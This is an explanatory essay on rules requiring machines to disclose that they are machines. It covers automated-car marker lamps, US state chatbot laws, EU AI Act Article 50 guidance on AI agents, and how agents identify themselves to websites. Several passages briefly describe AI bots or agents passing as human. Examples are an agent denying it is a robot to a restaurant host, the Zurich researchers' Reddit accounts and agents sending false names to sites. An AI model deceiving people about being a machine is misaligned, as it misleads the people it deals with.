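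People will start to assume that a car without a lit lamp has a human driver, even though a lit lamp would still be accurate. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 cars on a motorway are driving themselves, and half of those have lamps. Of the 9,000 cars without a lit lamp, 1,000 are driving themselves, or about 11%. If 8,000 of the cars are driving themselves and half of those have lamps, the share rises to 4,000 of 6,000, or about 67%. An optional lamp therefore becomes more misleading as automated cars spread, even if nobody misuses one.

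One proposal would let carmakers combine the marker lamp with the direction indicator, as long as the marker goes out on the side where the indicator is flashing (*ADS Marker Lamps*, also from September 2026). A cyclist beside a turning car might then see no turquoise light just when it would be most useful to know that the person behind the wheel can't respond to a wave. Front and rear marker lamps separate from the indicators would avoid this.

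American federal rules do less to protect the colour. The lighting standard, FMVSS 108, prohibits an additional lamp if it "impairs the effectiveness of lighting equipment required by this standard". As Smith quotes it, this test is about the car's other lights, so a turquoise lamp that doesn't interfere with the headlamps or brake lights could pass even if the car can't drive itself. State law may be stricter. Mercedes's Californian permit had to exempt it from two sections of the state's vehicle code.

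### A permanent badge or a lamp that switches

A permanent label avoids some of these problems. A special number plate has no wiring to fail, and the police can check it against a register. But it shows only that the car can drive itself. If the owner of a Level 3 car lets it drive itself for 5% of its mileage, anyone who takes the plate to mean "a machine is driving" will be wrong for the other 95%. On a robotaxi, that reading would nearly always be right, though it would be wrong when an employee drives the car back to the depot.

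Psychologists and engineers use the term *mode confusion* for this mistake of believing that a machine is in one mode when it is in another. In *Effects of Mode Distinction, User Visibility, and Vehicle Appearance on Mode Confusion*, Colley, Hummler and Rukzio at Ulm University tested ways to reduce it. They showed 59 Americans 12 short videos of an automated car slowing down with the word "STOPPING" on its display. Someone in the front seat wore a headset and made a selection gesture in the air, which a pedestrian could easily mistake for a warning to stay back.

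The car was an ordinary Volkswagen Passat, the same car with a conspicuous sensor, or a futuristic model. In half of the videos, a turquoise LED above the windscreen showed that the car was in automated mode. In half, tinted glass hid the person inside.

The LED helped a little. Participants rated the clarity of what the car was doing at 5.66 out of 7 with it and 5.47 without, and their trust rose from 3.46 to 3.56 out of 5. With the LED, they were also more likely to think, correctly, that the car was in control. The car's appearance had no significant effect of its own on any of these measures. Tinting the windscreen also made people more likely to think the car was in control, but less willing to cross as it approached.

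However, when the researchers asked directly whether the passenger's behaviour had confused them, neither the LED nor the car's appearance made a significant difference. Participants had also heard an explanation of the LED before every video. The researchers cite earlier work by Hensch and colleagues in which people without an explanation mistook such lights for warnings, or the car for an emergency vehicle.

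The comparison also favored permanent cues more than a real street would. The car was driving itself in all 12 videos, so a roof sensor could not mislead anyone. A better experiment would include the same car with a human driver and the LED off. People who relied on the sensor would then wrongly think the car was driving itself, while those who relied on the LED would avoid this mistake if they noticed it was off.

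China is moving towards using both special plates and marker lamps. Huanqiu reports that Beijing, Chongqing and other cities have issued special plates to Level 3 cars in road trials. Under the draft standard, these cars could also have a turquoise lamp. Someone who saw the plate without a turquoise light would have good reason to think a human was driving, but only if the lamp became compulsory for cars with that plate.

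### What police and emergency crews need to know

The California Highway Patrol reminds its officers that the occupant of a Mercedes in automated mode is a "fallback-ready user", not the driver, so several rules for drivers don't apply. Officers can recognise the mode by blue-green lights on the car's dashboard, steering column and exterior. Mercedes had to keep a copy of the permit in each test car and show it on request.

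That works for a small fleet with trained employees at the wheel. With thousands of privately owned cars, an officer would need to see the lamp before stopping anyone, because the occupant may take over to pull in, which turns the lamp off. The occupant could then claim it had been lit a moment earlier, and somebody would have to check the car's records.

After a crash, the lamp is even less useful. It might be dark because the system switched itself off, the occupant grabbed the wheel or the battery failed, so it doesn't show who was driving a few seconds earlier. China has a mandatory standard for recording data on automated driving. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes September 2026 guidance from the Supreme People's Court that lets courts order manufacturers and other holders of such records to hand them over.

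Ambulance and fire crews need to know what the car will do next. One of the September proposals to the UN's lighting experts lists easier passage for emergency vehicles among the reasons for the lamp. Presumably, an ambulance driver who saw a turquoise lamp ahead would know not to wait for the person in the car to react to the siren. But a firefighter about to reach into a damaged car needs to be sure that it won't move, and an unlit lamp can't guarantee that.

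If the car is empty, the crew also need someone to call. Shanghai's rules for test vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require operators to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. This helps a crew only if they can identify the operator, and a marker lamp looks the same on every company's cars.

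## American law: disclosure where a person would be misled

American lawmakers have written disclosure duties for software that talks or writes, but these are narrower than a marker lamp, which is visible to everyone nearby, including people who don't care who is driving. No federal statute requires bots in general to identify themselves. Whether a bot must do so depends on the state and on what triggers that state's law: the operator's intent, the likely effect on a reasonable person, a direct question, or the start of a conversation.

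*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with laws on consumer chatbots in June 2026. Hawaii then became the twelfth, and the total was still 12 on 1 September, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Nine of those laws do not take effect until 2027. California and New York have since passed more laws, but both states were already counted. The count excludes Maine, New Jersey and Utah, whose disclosure laws mainly concern commerce. With them, at least 15 states require operators to disclose in some situation that a person is dealing with a machine.

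### Intent to mislead

California's SB 1001 has been in force since 1 July 2019. Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), someone breaks the law only if all of these are true:

1. They use a bot, meaning an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person".
2. The bot communicates online with somebody in California.
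3. They intend "to mislead the other person about its artificial identity".
4. They do this in order to deceive that person about the content of the communication.
5. Their aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

The fourth condition is the strangest, because a bot can pretend to be human without meeting it. Suppose a shop's bot calls itself Julie, claims to be human and quotes the correct price for a kettle. The customer has been misled only about who is speaking. A prosecutor would have to find a lie about the goods or persuade a court that the speaker's identity is part of the content. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that such facts "may often be hard to prove".

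The March 2018 version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), covered any online communication intended to mislead, whatever the subject. The law as passed is narrower, but its ban still applies on small forums. The statute defines "online platform" as one with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, but uses the term only to exempt hosting companies and other service providers from any duty. EFF welcomed the narrower law and described it, not quite accurately, as aimed at platforms of that size.

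AB 410, which would have widened SB 1001, was held in committee on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

### What a reasonable person would believe

Maine's law does not require intent to deceive. Under the Maine Legislature's *Communications with Consumers via Artificial Intelligence* (2025), nobody may use a chatbot in trade in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing it is human, unless they clearly tell the consumer that it is not. The law covers speech as well as text. According to DLA Piper, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the chatbot misled or harmed anyone.

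California applies a similar test to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025, requires a notice if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human" (California Legislature, *California § 22602*, 2025). "Would" is a higher bar than Maine's "may", so a chatbot that fools some sensible people but not most could need a notice in Maine but not in California.

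A test based on reasonable belief also changes over time without anyone amending it. The duty to disclose shrinks as people come to expect machines, because a reasonable person is then less likely to assume that a voice is human, but it grows as machines become more convincing. A company has to guess whether the law requires disclosure, and since a notice takes one sentence, its lawyers will usually tell it to disclose anyway. DLA Piper gives advertisers this advice.

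### Customer service in California

AB 1609 applies the reasonable-person test to customer service. California's governor signed it on 28 September 2026. It sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's general rule.

AB 1609 covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), such a business may not "represent that a customer service chatbot is a human" and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled". The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a website notice is not enough for a phone bot.

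Most of the law is about letting customers reach a person. During business hours, a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a human. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or to give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes each and an hour in total. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can sue. Hospitals (for care, scheduling and billing), consumer reporting agencies and lines reserved for other businesses are exempt, as are some telecoms and water services that comply with the state's own service rules.

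Summaries of AB 1609 can be out of date because the bill changed a lot before it was enacted. One draft in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) gave companies five minutes to provide a human and punished only a "pattern or practice" of violations. GovBuddy's summary still includes a power for the attorney general to write regulations, which is not in the enacted text.

A union of communications workers sponsored AB 1609, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) includes the remark that "everybody hates them". The bill's supporters mainly wanted to protect jobs and spare customers from being stuck with a machine, and were less concerned about deception. But the right to speak to a human makes the disclosure more useful. Someone who phones their bank and learns they are talking to a bot can usually only tolerate it or hang up, whereas under AB 1609 they can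 ask for a person.

The law is less clear about people who aren't customers yet. It covers service to "prospective" customers, but it defines a customer as a California resident and determines residence by account address, which a person without an account doesn't have.

### A direct question

Utah's general rule, set out in the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires a supplier using generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only if the consumer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know. "Are you a human or an AI?" plainly meets that standard, but "Is anybody there?" probably doesn't.

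The rule is stricter for licensed occupations. For example, a therapist who uses generative AI to give clients mental health advice must disclose this prominently at the start, even if the client doesn't ask.

Utah also lets companies avoid arguments over what counts as a clear question by protecting them from enforcement if the AI discloses what it is at the outset and throughout the interaction. A company whose chatbot might give the wrong answer mid-conversation has good reason to do this, so the duty to answer becomes close to a duty to announce. The statute also bars companies from defending a breach of consumer law by pointing out that the AI made the statement.

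### Notice at the start, and again every three hours

New Jersey has the simplest trigger for disclosure. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019), which the governor approved on 21 January 2020, requires disclosure "at the outset of the communication or interaction". It applies to online bots that advertise or sell goods or property, or that ask people to back a candidate, a party or one side of a ballot question. Nobody has to show intent or that anyone was likely to be misled. Penalties run from $2,500 for a first offence to $10,000 for a third.

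The companion chatbot laws go furthest. New York's, in force since 5 November 2025, requires a notice at the beginning of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and "at least every three hours" while it continues, according to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). Washington's HB 2225 has the same three-hour interval and takes effect on 1 January 2027. For minors, the interval is an hour, as Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, record. (Some summaries confuse the bills. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) also gives Washington's law the number SB 1546, which belongs to Oregon's.)

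Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots "from claiming to be human, including when asked", according to the engrossed text from the Washington State Legislature. Hardly anyone disputes this duty to answer truthfully, although Washington's rule covers only companion chatbots.

A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026, regulates what chatbots say as well as the notices they give. From January, companion chatbots may not suggest to anyone under 18 that they are real people or have emotions (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law resembles the half of Walsh's proposed law that concerns design, since a chatbot that opens with a disclosure and then tells a young user it loves them would still break the New York rule.

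The American laws that require the most frequent announcements do little for bystanders. They apply to companion chatbots, whose users have generally chosen to talk to one and are the least likely to be mistaken about what it is. The reminders are meant for users who know the chatbot is a machine but may lose sight of that after hours of conversation.

### Three encounters

The table below shows how the main laws apply to a shop's chatbot, a political bot that replies to strangers online, and a consumer's AI agent that phones a restaurant.

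| Law | Shop's chatbot | Political bot | Agent phoning a restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Only with intent to deceive | Only with intent to deceive, and about a vote | No |
| California, AB 1609 | Only for companies above $500 million | No | No |
| Maine | If it may mislead | No | No |
| New Jersey | Yes, in sales and advertising | Yes, in elections | No |
| Utah | If the customer asks | No | No |
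| Companion chatbot laws | Usually exempt | No | No |

Of the cases here, the law best covers the shop's chatbot. If its chat window reads "Ask Sophie", a customer in Maine should get a notice, and so should one in New Jersey if the chatbot is selling something. A customer in Utah may have to ask. In California, the shop's duty depends on its size. A chain with $600 million in revenue has to disclose if people are likely to be misled, whereas a shop with $40 million is subject only to SB 1001 and can stay silent as long as it doesn't intend to deceive. The companion laws mostly exempt business chatbots, though Tobey and colleagues note that Hawaii's does not.

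Of these states, only New Jersey has a straightforward disclosure duty for the political bot. California's law also covers elections, but a bot that posts its operator's sincere arguments under a human name might not deceive anyone about their content. Neither law covers a bot that argues about immigration when no vote is approaching. The Zurich researchers' Reddit accounts tried to change minds on many subjects and had nothing to sell, so neither law would have applied to most of them, even if no human had reviewed the comments.

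The agent phoning a restaurant falls outside every state law in the table. SB 1001 and New Jersey's act apply only online. Maine's law protects consumers and Utah's regulates suppliers, but here the consumer is using the machine. If the host asked whether the caller was a robot and the agent denied it, none of these statutes would prohibit the lie. Fraud law might, but probably only if the restaurant lost something by believing it.

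This gap comes from the kind of law the states have used. Consumer protection law is designed for cases where a business has the machine and a member of the public needs protecting. With personal agents, these roles can easily be reversed, as when a customer's agent asks a shop assistant for a refund. The law fits even less well when an agent emails a volunteer about a changed shift, because nobody is buying or selling anything. SB 1001 became law in the same year as the Duplex demonstration, but it wouldn't have applied to that call.

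### AI voices on the phone

Federal law restricts some phone calls that use AI-generated voices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to mobile phones and homes unless the person called has consented beforehand. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under the Act. A few weeks earlier, calls imitating President Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary.

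The FCC's rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by stating who is responsible for the call. This tells the person who answers who is behind the call, but not that a machine is speaking. A voice that opens with "I'm calling on behalf of Riverside Dental" could satisfy the rule and still pass for a human receptionist. Later in 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose the use of AI as well, but the proposal doesn't seem to have become a binding rule.

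The consent requirement protects the people it covers more than a label would, because without their consent the call shouldn't be made at all. But it generally doesn't cover calls to a restaurant's landline. A plumber who takes bookings on a mobile is better protected on paper, though a caller could argue that advertising the number amounts to consent. Courts may also disagree with the FCC about what counts as an artificial voice. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that judges in private lawsuits under the Act don't have to follow the agency's interpretation.

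### Whether a state can compel the disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. EFF objected to the original SB 1001 partly on this ground.

Courts are more tolerant of compelled disclosure in advertising. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Whether a salesman is a computer program is a factual matter and hardly controversial, so Maine's law and AB 1609 look fairly safe, particularly as both apply only where somebody could be misled. New Jersey's sales rule is a little more vulnerable to challenge because it requires the notice even from a bot that nobody would mistake for a person.

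Disclosure is harder to defend when the speech is political. The Court held in *McIntyre* (1995) that Ohio could not ban anonymous election leaflets, and a campaign could argue that New Jersey is similarly making it include a statement it would rather leave out. Defenders of the law have a good reply in *Riley* (1988). The Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money reached charity, but indicated that a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. Disclosing that a speaker is a bot is more like that than like disclosing a name, because it describes the kind of speaker without revealing who is behind it. However, the Court's remark about professional status was in a footnote, and the case did not require it to decide that question.

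No court seems to have ruled on whether SB 1001 is constitutional, perhaps because the law is so narrow. It mostly prohibits deception, which is much easier to defend than a duty to label.

### Few cases so far

A narrow law is also harder to enforce. SB 1001 has no penalties of its own and gives people who are misled no right to sue, although Proskauer points out that state officials could use California's unfair competition law. In more than seven years, nobody seems to have won a published case under SB 1001.

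In the best-known penalty involving an AI voice, the FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million, but the violation was falsifying the caller ID. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. The states relied on general consumer protection law, and the case concerns the company's own users.

Private lawsuits may change this. Washington treats a breach of its companion law as an unfair or deceptive practice, so individual consumers can sue for damages and legal fees (Mayer Brown, 2026). AB 1609 instead relies on prosecutors. A $5,000 fine is only 0.001% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, so the deterrent depends on whether prosecutors can count each misleading conversation as a separate violation, which the text doesn't settle.

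The federal government could also block these state laws. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge their AI laws in court. But an executive order can't override a state statute. Only Congress or a court can do that, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The order also called for federal legislation to override state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. If Congress did this, the rules protecting children from companion chatbots would probably survive, but those protecting bystanders, like Maine's and New Jersey's, would be at greater risk.

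Even then, a seller couldn't always keep quiet. DLA Piper notes that the Federal Trade Commission Act already requires disclosure when a chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect what a consumer does. Disclosure sharply reduced purchases in Luo and colleagues' sales experiment, which is strong evidence that a chatbot's presence affects what consumers do. A company that loses more from disclosure will therefore find it harder to argue that the law allowed it to say nothing.

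## European law: disclosure by default, including to third parties

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design certain AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page covers systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies). A restaurant host in Lyon therefore has a right to know that a caller is a machine, which a host in California doesn't have under the state's bot laws. Unlike the American laws, the article doesn't depend on a sale, an election or an intent to mislead. It has exceptions for cases where the machine is obvious and for law enforcement.

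The European Commission set out its reading of the article on 20 July in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But Greenberg Traurig, writing about an earlier draft in *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, points out that such guidelines carry "considerable practical importance".

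The duty falls on the provider, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A business that only uses the system is a "deployer" and has no duty under Article 50(1). Providers outside the EU must comply if people use their system's output in the EU, though unforeseeable use there doesn't by itself trigger the duty.

### Four conditions

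Article 50(1) applies only if all of these are true:

1. *The machine is an AI system.* Out-of-office emails and simple rule-based replies don't count.
2. *The provider intends it to interact.* The person and the system must each be able to respond to what the other says or does. A single exchange is enough, and either side may start it. A gate that scans faces doesn't count.
3. *The interaction is direct.* The AI itself must communicate with the person. If a customer service worker uses AI to help write replies, the customer is still dealing with the worker.
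4. *The other party is a human being.* Programs can call each other in the background without disclosing anything, as long as their output isn't meant to reach a person.

The third condition will probably cause the most arguments, because companies can put a human between the AI and the public. Under the guidelines, the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose. A message is exempt only if a human has properly reviewed it and sends it as the main person in the conversation. Stibbe lawyers add in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that the human can't simply copy and paste the AI's suggestions. This is stricter than California's failed AB 410, which would have exempted bots with some human oversight.

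The Zurich researchers reviewed their Reddit comments before posting them, so this condition might have excused them if their review was careful enough. They might also have relied on the Act's exclusion for AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can distinguish AI from humans in conversation. Ethical rules still apply under that exclusion, and it may not cover a study that uses a commercial model.

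### Agents must name the person they act for

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines applies these conditions to AI agents. It covers any agent "capable of interacting" with people while performing a task such as making a booking, negotiating a contract or buying something. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for.

When providers can't predict whom an agent will meet, as is often the case, they must design its architecture and instructions so that it identifies itself wherever it is "reasonably likely" to interact with a person. An employee who answers on behalf of a company counts as a person. Providers can't avoid this duty by having one agent delegate the interaction to another. Agents must also identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation.

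The duty to name the principal is new in the final version. The draft the European Commission (2026) published in May required an agent only to disclose that it was an agent. The Commission says it added the duty because people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for its actions. The guidelines therefore call for disclosure of both machine status and ownership, which people in the wider debate often treat as alternatives. Duplex, as VentureBeat tested it in 2018, would have met neither requirement.

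This goes beyond the wording of the Act. The Act never uses the word "agent", and Conventus Law notes that the Commission considered amending the Act to add the concept but decided against it. The Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, whereas paragraph 31 covers those "capable" of it. William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, on the draft, describes a shift from disclosure where interaction is certain to disclosure wherever it is plausible. Article 50(1) requires that people be informed that they are dealing with AI, but doesn't mention whose AI it is.

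The difference between "intended" and "capable" may matter less than it seems. The Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional material. A company that advertises an agent for requesting refunds from shops can hardly deny that it intends the agent to deal with shop staff. Intent is harder to show when a file-sorting agent unexpectedly emails the user's colleague.

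The duty to name the principal has less support in the text. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) quotes Recital 27 of the Act, under which transparency includes "appropriate traceability". This supports the Commission's position, but a recital explains a law and doesn't create duties by itself. A court could well accept that agents must disclose that they are machines but reject the duty to name the principal.

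### What counts as telling someone

Providers may choose how to disclose, as long as the disclosure is clear and comes no later than the first interaction. An agent's email could have an AI label at the top, and a phone bot could say that it is an AI when the call begins. One prominent notice is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or AI companions.

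The Commission considers some methods insufficient by themselves. A statement in the terms and conditions doesn't inform a plumber or a restaurant host, because only the agent's user has accepted those terms. Machine-readable marks, such as metadata, fail because people can't perceive them, and a signed identity that only a website's server can read would presumably fail for the same reason.

Vague wording isn't enough either. The Commission gives the example of "assistant", which could describe a human, so Duplex's revised opening, "Hi. I'm the Google Assistant", might not be enough today. A general banner reading "Services on this website use AI" is also inadequate, because it doesn't tell visitors whether AI is answering them.

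An agent must also disclose what it is whenever somebody asks or seems likely to be confused about it. The May draft only encouraged this.

### Two narrow exceptions

A provider can skip the disclosure if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with AI. The provider must first work out who is likely to meet the system, including people it isn't aimed at. For a machine in a public place, that means anyone there. The provider then considers whether an average member of that audience would realise they are dealing with AI. The exception applies only if there is "almost no doubt left".

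An AI coding tool sold only to professional developers passes this test, but a helpdesk chatbot for the public doesn't. The provider can't rely on the exception if the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities to whom it would be less obvious that they are dealing with a machine.

The reasonable-person tests in Maine and California require less disclosure as people come to expect machines. The Commission tries to prevent this in Europe by stating that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one. On its reading, the exception for obvious cases narrows as machines become more convincing. But a court might decide that the Act's well-informed person can recognise machines more easily than the Commission assumes, and the Stibbe lawyers on Lexgo expect the meaning of "obviousness" to be contested.

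They also point out that Article 50(1) has no exception for art or satire, although the Act's deepfake rule makes allowances for both. In Europe, the satirical bot that EFF defended would have to identify itself as a bot even if that spoiled the satire. A bot that only posts poems and never responds to anyone probably falls outside the rule, which covers only systems that interact with people.

The law-enforcement exception covers systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. An AI undercover agent therefore needn't tell a suspect that it is a machine. The exception doesn't cover a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public, or an investigative system when the police use it for something else.

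The draft would have extended this exception to private companies that the law authorises to fight crime, such as banks and security firms, but the final guidelines mention only public authorities. A bank that wanted a bot to pose as a gullible customer and waste fraudsters' time could still point out that the Act itself doesn't limit the exception to public bodies.

### A plumber, a pet, a car and a robot

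Suppose Ana Ortiz's agent emails a plumber about a leaking tap. She has no duty to disclose anything, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. ICTRecht's *Transparency for AI agents* similarly advises that consumers needn't tell third parties that an agent is acting for them. But the company that provides the agent must build it to open with something like "I am an AI agent writing for Ana Ortiz".

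If Ms Ortiz reads and corrects the draft and then sends it herself, the email needs no label. If she taps "approve" without reading it, it probably does, though the provider may not be able to tell whether she read it. The provider would need to design the agent to refuse if she tells it to leave the label out, because the Commission expects people to be informed regardless of who the user is, but she could still paste the text into her own email.

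The Commission gives a lifelike robot pet as one example of a machine that isn't obviously a machine. Its owner presumably knows what it is, but a visiting child or a neighbour with dementia may not. The Commission doesn't explain how a robot cat should disclose that it is a machine. A tone alone wouldn't be enough, so the provider might put a tag on the collar or have the cat speak a sentence when somebody first strokes it. A robot dog with visible joints and a plastic shell would be more obviously a machine, though not necessarily to everyone who might meet it.

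For automated cars, Article 50(1) will probably be displaced by other parts of the Act:

1. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists the EU's vehicle regulations. Under these, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, as Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* explains.
2. Article 6(1) classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that the annex covers and that needs such third-party approval. Software that drives a car should qualify.
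3. For high-risk AI in Section B products, Article 2(2) switches off nearly all of the Act. The version in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, leaves only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 generally in force. Article 50 isn't among them.

The vehicle rules don't restore the duty either. Article 109, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain rules for vehicles, but those requirements don't include Article 50.

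The classification in Article 6(1) doesn't apply to these products until 2 August 2028, so someone could argue that no driving software is "classified as high-risk" before then and that Article 50(1) applies to cars in the meantime. A court may well reject this reading, because it would be strange for lawmakers to impose a duty for two years and then lift it. Even if a court accepted it, someone would have to show that a car that brakes for pedestrians is "intended to interact" with them, and the Commission's examples include no cars. European law therefore requires an agent to identify itself to a plumber, while separate rules on marker lamps cover whether cyclists are told who is driving.

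The Commission lists humanoid robots among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. If a humanoid robot helps travellers in a station, its visible motors might make its nature obvious to most people, but a blind traveller may hear only a natural voice, so the robot should say that it is a machine.

However, the Omnibus also moved the EU's machinery regulation into Section B. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reads this as meaning that only the provisions named in Article 2(2) apply to all AI-enabled machinery. But Article 2(2) itself concerns only high-risk AI, and the Omnibus adds that software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance is not a safety component. On this narrower reading, software that only answers travellers' questions must still disclose that it is AI, while software that prevents the robot from colliding with them need not. If one AI system does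 both, the robot could be exempt from the disclosure duty altogether once the 2028 rules apply.

### Who enforces the duty

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office oversees AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

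The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's dots if they run on OpenAI's own models, while a national authority supervises an agent that a start-up builds on someone else's model. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which wrote the guidelines, so the Commission will also enforce the duty against some of the largest providers, subject to review by the Court of Justice.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office impose daily penalties on companies that obstruct an investigation or ignore an order to comply.

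Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, even if they have never been the provider's customer. California's AB 1609, by contrast, relies on public prosecutors for enforcement.

The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has applied since August to old systems as well as new ones. The Omnibus gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but it did not extend the deadline for this duty. Guidance for providers from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, covers agents as well as chatbots.

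### Objections to the Commission's approach

One objection is that agents will disclose too much. A provider risks a large fine for omitting a required label but breaks no rule by adding an unnecessary one, so cautious providers will label everything an agent sends. People may then stop reading the labels. The Commission acknowledges this risk of "banner blindness" and asks for proportionate notices, but its broad reading of paragraph 31 encourages providers to add more labels.

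Still, a label on every agent's message is at least true, and the guidelines don't require companies to label messages that humans wrote. Better guidance on web forms would help, because when an agent books a table through a form, the provider has to guess whether the host will read the request or only software will process it.

Providers can also complain that they bear the whole burden for situations they don't control. They can easily add an opening line, but it is harder to ensure that every later question reliably gets a truthful answer. The Commission takes feasibility and small companies' resources into account when providers choose a format. It is also more efficient for one provider to build in the disclosure than for millions of users to remember it.

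Article 50(1) places the duty only on providers, which leaves a gap. A shop that uses another company's chatbot could give it a human name and photograph and tell it never to mention AI. The shop wouldn't breach the article, although European consumer law may still treat the pretence as misleading. The authorities would have to pursue the provider for letting the shop do it.

The duty to name the principal creates a privacy problem. Someone who phones a plumber to ask about prices doesn't have to give their name, but an agent calling for them apparently has to give it. A patient asking a clinic whether it treats a particular condition has even more reason to stay anonymous. The Commission could fix this by letting agents withhold the name until they make a booking or a commitment, since the plumber or clinic has little need to hold anyone accountable before then. The guidelines contain no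 such exception, but the Commission has promised to review them in light of experience.

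## Whether AI agents should identify themselves to websites

European law requires an agent to identify itself as an AI to a plumber or a shop assistant, but not to a web server. If Ms Ortiz's agent buys a kettle online and no employee takes part in the sale, Article 50(1) does not require disclosure. The deception argument is also weaker here, because nobody at the shop has formed a belief about who is buying the kettle. But the shop's owners may still want to know which visitors are agents so they can manage or block them.

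### What a site can learn from a request

An agent can identify itself to a website by putting its name in the user-agent string it sends with each request. ChatGPT, for example, sends the name "ChatGPT-User" when it fetches a page to answer someone's question. But nothing stops a program from sending a false name.

Browsers have been sending misleading user-agent strings for years. Chrome's contains the names "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari" as well as its own. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the technical blog Educated Guesswork, explains that many sites search the string for familiar names and disable features for browsers they don't recognise. New browsers therefore borrow the names of established ones.

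Even a truthful user-agent string may not show whether a person or an AI is in control. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI Assistant that can click and type for the user, who otherwise does the browsing. If every request carried the name "Comet", the string would show only that the browser can act by itself, just as a permanent badge on a Level 3 car would show only that the car can drive itself. To show who is in control, the string would have to change whenever the Assistant took over, like a marker lamp that lights up when the car is driving itself.

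A site can set rules for programs by user-agent name in robots.txt, a public file that lists the pages each program should stay away from. A well-behaved program fetches the file, looks for its name and follows the rules under it. Amazon says its crawlers do this but may use a copy up to 30 days old, so a new ban could take a month to reach them.

A robots.txt file can't detect or stop anyone, so it works only on programs that have a name and comply. Most large AI companies' crawlers comply, but some don't. Meta's personal agent, Muse, didn't have to break the rules. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse had no user-agent name for Amazon to put in the file.

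A signed agent identity is much harder to fake. The main proposal, Web Bot Auth, works like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent signs parts of each request with the private key and adds a header, called Signature-Agent, that shows where to find the public key.
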